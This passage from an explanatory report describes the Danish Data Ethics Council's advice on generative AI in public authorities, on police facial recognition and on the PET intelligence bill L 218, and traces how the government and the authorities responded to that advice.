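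In the seventh, the council wanted the guidelines to settle how authorities should set thresholds for an acceptable risk profile and what steps they must take to test a system. The report itself leaves these questions open and gives no figures. The council argued that without common rules, each authority wastes effort on the same problems, and some hesitate needlessly while others go too far.

*Håndtering af risici når offentlige myndigheder bruger generativ AI*, Dataetisk Råd's two-page brief for politicians, says the register should include each system's area of use, technical specifications, data architecture, any further training on special data, and role in the authority's work. The council noted that Helsinki and Amsterdam had experience with AI registers. In Denmark, KL had a map of municipal AI projects, but reporting to it was voluntary.

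Thomas Ploug, a professor of data and AI ethics at Aalborg University, supported the general approach when the report came out. He told the news agency Ritzau, in a story that DK Nyt carried, that it was central to separate high-risk uses, such as making diagnoses, from uses that merely make work easier.

### What the government did with them

Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, the member of the Folketing who had earlier asked whether a ministry had consulted the council, asked the digital minister, Caroline Stage, to comment on the recommendations. In *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 13. februar 2025*, dated 10 March 2025, Stage (2025) took a very positive view of the report and generally backed its recommendations. She agreed, as a starting point, that authorities should begin with low-risk uses, and noted that several recommendations matched the risk-based approach of the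 EU's AI Act. She said the government's task force for AI in the public sector would use the recommendations as input. Her reply is two short paragraphs long and does not mention the guidelines or the register, so her support committed her to very little.

The common guidelines do not seem to have followed. The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) already had a guide for managers, *Guide til offentlige myndigheder om ansvarlig anvendelse af generativ kunstig intelligens* (2024), which warned that answers could be wrong and suggested checking them against other sources. The agency promised to update it continually. A copy from June 2026 is retitled *Guide til offentlige myndigheder om brug af kunstig intelligens* (2024) and mentions Google's Gemini instead of its predecessor Bard, but it still lists only version 1 of January 2024. It contains no risk profile, error thresholds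 or required tests, and leaves the responsibility with each authority.

The government did work on a different obstacle, legal uncertainty. Datatilsynet holds that authorities often need a clear legal basis before they can use AI on personal data, and many laws do not mention AI. The legal scholars Küçüksu and Olsen report in *AI i den offentlige sektor* that only six of 22 completed public AI trials from an earlier programme went into operation, and that legal uncertainty was the second most common difficulty, after problems with data. This supports the council's view that authorities hesitate, though the cause was legal uncertainty rather than doubt about error rates.

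In February 2026 the agency published a draft law to deal with this. According to Dansk Selskab for Almen Medicin, the Danish society of general practitioners, it would have given authorities one general legal basis for developing and using AI on personal data (*Høringssvar vedr. udkast til forslag til lov om udvikling og anvendelse*, 2026). The society pointed out that the same basis would have to cover everything from routine administration to the analysis of sensitive health data. The government dropped the draft when it called an election.

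There is no sign of a national public register either. On 16 August 2026, the parliamentary ombudsman asked the digital ministry for a list of AI projects that cut across the state, with a short description and the status of each, and for any common guidelines on the state's use of AI (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Storskalaprojekter mv*, 2026). A register like the one the council proposed would have made much of that list unnecessary. Küçüksu and Olsen draw on a research database of public AI projects, and Danske Regioner, the association of the Danish regions, expects its members to need internal registers because of the AI Act. Neither the database nor the internal registers make the government responsible for a complete public overview.

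Meanwhile the authorities' plans have grown. In December 2025 the government, KL and Danske Regioner agreed on three large-scale projects: automatic documentation, such as minutes of conversations with citizens; a digital assistant for citizens and businesses; and digital assistants and decision support for staff. The government that took office in 2026 intends to continue them. Such minutes are summaries, which the council had found to be the most demanding use, and an assistant for citizens is the kind of chatbot whose answers no employee can check in advance. The projects don't necessarily conflict with the advice to start small, since authorities had by then had a couple of years to practise on easier tasks. But the rules on testing that the council asked for are still missing, and they matter more now than when it asked.

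It is less certain whether any authority now uses generative AI to assess cases. Küçüksu and Olsen describe an amendment to the student grants law meant to let the grants agency use AI to support its decisions on the disability supplement, but they do not say whether the AI is generative. According to KL's *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, municipalities gained a legal basis for AI in employment services on 1 February 2026 and may choose their own systems. The law now permits AI closer to individual decisions than before, but there is no documented Danish case of generative AI assessing the facts.

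The slides that accompanied Dataetisk Råd's *Generativ AI og offentlige myndigheder* (2025) include AI as decision support in social cases among the council's planned projects for 2025. The National Centre for Ethics lists no report on the subject for that year.

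## What has it said about facial recognition and mass data analysis by the state?

Facial recognition software finds a face in a picture, turns its features into a biometric code and compares that code with others. A passport gate compares the traveller only with the passport photo. A police search usually compares one face with many, either on live video or afterwards on recordings. The software returns the probability of a match. *Ansigtsgenkendelsesteknologi*, a report for the legal think tank Justitia (Eiriksson, 2024), gives the example of an 80% chance that a person on a video matches a person in a database. Somebody has to decide how high the probability must be to count as a match. Raising that threshold reduces wrong matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

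### The 2021 recommendations

On 26 October 2021 the council published recommendations on facial recognition in public spaces and other places open to everyone. Eiriksson restates four of them:

- Any wider use should follow a broad, open democratic debate and a data ethics impact assessment.
- The law should authorise the use clearly and specifically, and for a limited purpose.
- The use should not lead to the storage of biometric data.
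- A public register should list the uses, and users should be open about their purpose, methods and technology.

The third recommendation would probably still let a system compare a passer-by's face with a list of wanted people if it then deleted the code, but it would rule out keeping a permanent file of every passer-by's face.

None of the four is a ban. Eiriksson does want to ban the police from using facial recognition in real time, and names European and UN bodies that agree, but does not name the council. Justitia also wants a court order for every use, and would limit searches of recordings to dangerous crimes that carry at least eight years in prison. These proposals are easy to mistake for the council's because Eiriksson also sat in a council working group in 2025, the year the council returned to facial recognition.

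In 2022 the council followed up with a publication that explains the technology and includes a form for thinking through a planned use. The form covers topics including purpose, consent, the people affected and access to the data. It has separate questions on how many errors the technology makes and what those errors mean, a distinction the council later included in its risk profile for generative AI. Eiriksson filled in the form for the police, answering that nobody gives consent and that the people affected include random passers-by.

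The council has also advised on the state's use of data in the pandemic, but little is known about what it recommended. Its slides from a meeting with the Folketing's business committee (Erhvervsudvalget, *Præsentationer fra mødet med Dataetisk Råd den 25. november 2021*, 2021) list the contact-tracing app Smitte|stop and the corona pass among its contributions but don't include the advice itself.

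### How the police came to use it

At the start of 2024, Danish police used facial recognition very little. They had used it at passport control and were testing it to identify child victims of sexual abuse across large collections of images. One police district had bought a program with facial recognition on its own initiative in 2022 and used it in two such cases.

Justice minister Peter Hummelgaard told the Folketing on 4 March 2024 that the authorities should use the technology when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. According to Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 101 (Alm. del)* (2024), the government then had no plans to change the legal framework, and more systematic use would first require legal, practical and ethical consideration.

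Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, who put several of the Folketing's questions about the council's work, then asked whether the minister would start a data ethics assessment before deciding on wider police use, as the council had recommended in 2021. In his answer of 2 May, Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 127 (Alm. del)* (2024), Hummelgaard did not say yes or no. He said that data protection law sometimes requires an impact assessment and prior consultation of Datatilsynet, and that the ministry would consult the council on draft bills and administrative rules in its field.

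That promise had little effect on facial recognition, because the government extended its use without a bill. On 5 September 2024 the ministry notified the Folketing's Legal Affairs Committee (Retsudvalget) that the police could use it to investigate serious crimes against people, such as murder, aggravated violence, rape "and similar offences". *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse*, a legal article on the two uses that the police gained in 2024, finds that only political decisions guide them. This leaves it unclear which cases qualify and which databases the police may search. An earlier draft report by the committee, from 2022, would have made the government explain how it ensured "mandatory consultation" of the council, but the draft left blank how many members supported this.

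The Danish law enforcement act (retshåndhævelsesloven) sets the general rules. It forbids the police to process biometric data to identify someone unless this is strictly necessary, for instance to investigate a crime. The EU's AI Act is more specific, restricting real-time use to a few purposes and requiring a court order. Those provisions do not bind Danish police because Denmark has an opt-out from EU cooperation on justice, although Eiriksson notes that Denmark could choose to join them.

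In a letter of 17 November 2025, *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse til retshåndhævende formål*, Datatilsynet examined a Copenhagen police pilot project that searches video recordings for faces and objects. The National Police had written the legally required impact assessment, which Datatilsynet found thorough, but it thought the assessment rated several risks too low.

The main problem was the phrase "similar offences". The police's list of crimes that could count as serious included threats, blackmail and robbery. Their examples of "similar offences" included harassment of public employees and child abduction, and they had deliberately left the list open, partly to cover acts that the Folketing might criminalise later. Datatilsynet urged them to specify the offences, preferably in law. The council had asked for much the same four years earlier, but Datatilsynet based its request on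 data protection principles and did not mention the council.

### What the PET bill would have allowed

The council was more openly critical of the bill on PET, the intelligence service. Hummelgaard introduced it on 25 April 2025 as bill L 218, Justitsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025). The government argued that the high threat level made effective digital tools necessary. The existing rules require a specific reason each time PET collects data, so PET cannot search large amounts of data for unknown patterns.

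The consultation was too short for the council to give a substantive reply. On 19 June, after it had ended, the council sent its eight-page assessment, *Dataetisk konsekvensvurdering af lovforslag om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025), to the Folketing's digitalisation committee, not to the Legal Affairs Committee, which was handling the bill.

According to the assessment, the bill would have relaxed three restrictions. The first is that PET has to ask another authority for particular information and explain why it needs it. Under the bill, PET could have been given direct electronic access to the authority's registers, or received whole datasets. The authority would have lost its chance to question a request, or to warn that the data were unreliable or easy to misread.

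Second, PET may only process information that will probably matter to its work, judged case by case. The bill would have created a "special environment" where PET could gather whole datasets from public sources and other authorities if each dataset as a whole was relevant enough. The datasets could include data about people who were not suspected of anything.

Third, PET could have linked these datasets, stored them for up to 20 years and run "general analyses", meaning automated searches for patterns across potentially the whole population. It could not have searched for a named person in the special environment, but if an analysis pointed to somebody, PET could have moved that person's information to its ordinary system and investigated further.

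### The questions in the council's assessment

The council used a tool it had developed for projects that link data from different sources. The tool consists of an assessment form and an impact analysis, and takes users through questions about consequences and ways to prevent harm. The council reported only on the questions where it found the most serious problems.

| Question | What the council wanted from the Folketing |
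|---|---|
| Are all the purposes strictly necessary? | Insist on reasons for the new powers, including how well mass analysis works compared with targeted methods |
| Will other authorities receive the results? | Set clear legal limits on sharing and keep parliamentary control over later extensions |
| Could the linking harm citizens? | Consider stricter tests of relevance and shorter storage |
| Could it harm society in unintended ways? | Consider limits on data sharing between PET and other authorities |
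| Are the precautions sufficient? | Consider more protection, such as anonymising the large datasets |

The second question concerns "function creep", where the state gradually uses a surveillance tool for purposes other than the original one. PET must already assist the ordinary police, and the bill would have widened its right to pass on information. Data gathered to prevent terrorism could therefore be used in ordinary police work.

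### Four objections

Dataetisk Råd accepted that there could be legitimate reasons to strengthen PET's analysis, but found nothing concrete in the bill to show that mass collection would help. It cited two American studies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal watchdog, concluded in 2014 that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records had not been essential to preventing terrorist attacks. The New America Foundation, a think tank, examined 225 terrorism cases and found that the agency's mass surveillance had an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8% of them, or about four cases.

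The American figures are weak evidence about PET, because telephone records differ from Danish public registers and methods of analysis have improved a great deal since 2014. Counting only the cases that surveillance started also leaves out those where it helped later. The council conceded in a footnote that PET's methods could be more effective, and in the main text that secrecy makes all such programmes hard to evaluate. Its better argument, which does not depend on these figures, is that the state should have to justify an intrusion on this scale.

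An example with invented numbers shows why effectiveness matters so much when a search covers everyone. Suppose 600 people in a population of six million are planning serious violence. An analysis that flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 540 people correctly and about 6,000 wrongly, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. PET might still find the list a useful starting point, but it would have to look into thousands of innocent people. A targeted search of a much smaller group, in which a larger share of people are dangerous, would produce far fewer false leads.

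**Proportionality.** The council objected to storing data on potentially all Danes for 20 years with weak protection. PET could have linked health information with records of people's online behaviour bought from data brokers. Over 20 years the information could become outdated or misleading, and the collection would attract hackers. Leaving out sensitive categories would not solve the problem, because linked data can reveal a person's religion or politics even when neither is recorded. Linking is also unusually easy in Denmark, because every public register identifies a person by the same number.

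The council made the bill look looser than it was on one point. Its assessment says that PET could collect datasets that "may" matter to its work, from public sources or other authorities. But for data from other authorities, the bill required that the dataset as a whole could be *assumed* to matter. Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 26 fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025) explains that PET would need fairly concrete grounds, could take an entire register only in exceptional cases, and would need especially weighty reasons to collect health data. These limits weaken the impression that PET could copy any register it liked, but they don't resolve the objections about 20 years of storage or about what PET could do with the data after collecting it.

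**Transparency.** The bill did not say which algorithms PET would use, and it described the permitted analyses so broadly that the council thought almost any statistical method would qualify. The council gave its own examples of what the wording might permit, such as monitoring topics on social media, mapping people's social networks and looking for suspicious patterns in purchases and library loans. PET had not announced plans to do these things. The council accepted that PET may have to keep its algorithms secret from the public, but thought this should not rule out democratic control altogether. It wanted the Folketing to see technical specifications and evidence that the methods work.

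**Safeguards.** People would have had no right to see or correct their data in the special environment. The council also doubted that the ban on searching for named people would achieve much. An analyst could find the same person without a name by searching for a nurse of a certain age in a certain small town. The council's proposal to anonymise the datasets has a similar weakness, since a few ordinary details are often enough to identify somebody. The assessment does not discuss the independent board that oversees the Danish intelligence services, although the other gaps would matter less if that board's oversight were good.

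For society as a whole, the council worried that people who know the state may be analysing their data become more cautious, even about legal activities. It cited a study by the Norwegian data protection authority in which 26% of people said they had refrained from signing petitions, and 16% said they had limited their online searches, for fear of how others might interpret the data. The council noted that researchers agree such "chilling effects" are hard to measure. The Norwegian figures are self-reported and can't show how much a Danish law on PET would add. The Danish doctors' association had also raised concerns, telling the Folketing in May that the bill could damage patients' trust in medical confidentiality.

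### What happened to the bill

Dataetisk Råd recommended that the Folketing not pass the bill without extensive changes. It also suggested that the Folketing set up a privacy commission to examine the balance between security and privacy before going further. The council considered the questions too far-reaching to settle in a single bill, and offered to help the commission.

Hummelgaard had asked the Legal Affairs Committee on 8 May to postpone the bill, six weeks before the council sent its assessment, so the council did not cause the delay. In its 8 July answer to the doctors, Justitsministeriet said the minister expected to invite the parties to negotiate. Those talks would have been a natural occasion to make the changes the council wanted, but there is no known reply to the council.

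It is unclear what happened to L 218 after that. A Danish bill lapses if the Folketing has not passed it by the end of the parliamentary year or before an election, so unless L 218 passed by early October 2025, the government would have had to reintroduce it. The March 2026 election brought in a new government and a new justice minister, Nicolai Wammen. B.T.'s *Minister bekræfter lov om fodlænke på ustraffede* (2026) reported that Wammen confirmed plans in August for another bill involving PET, which would allow electronic tags on people whom PET considers dangerously radicalised, even without a conviction. That bill doesn't concern mass data analysis, and its revival doesn't show whether the government will reintroduce L 218. It is also unclear what happened to the proposed privacy commission.
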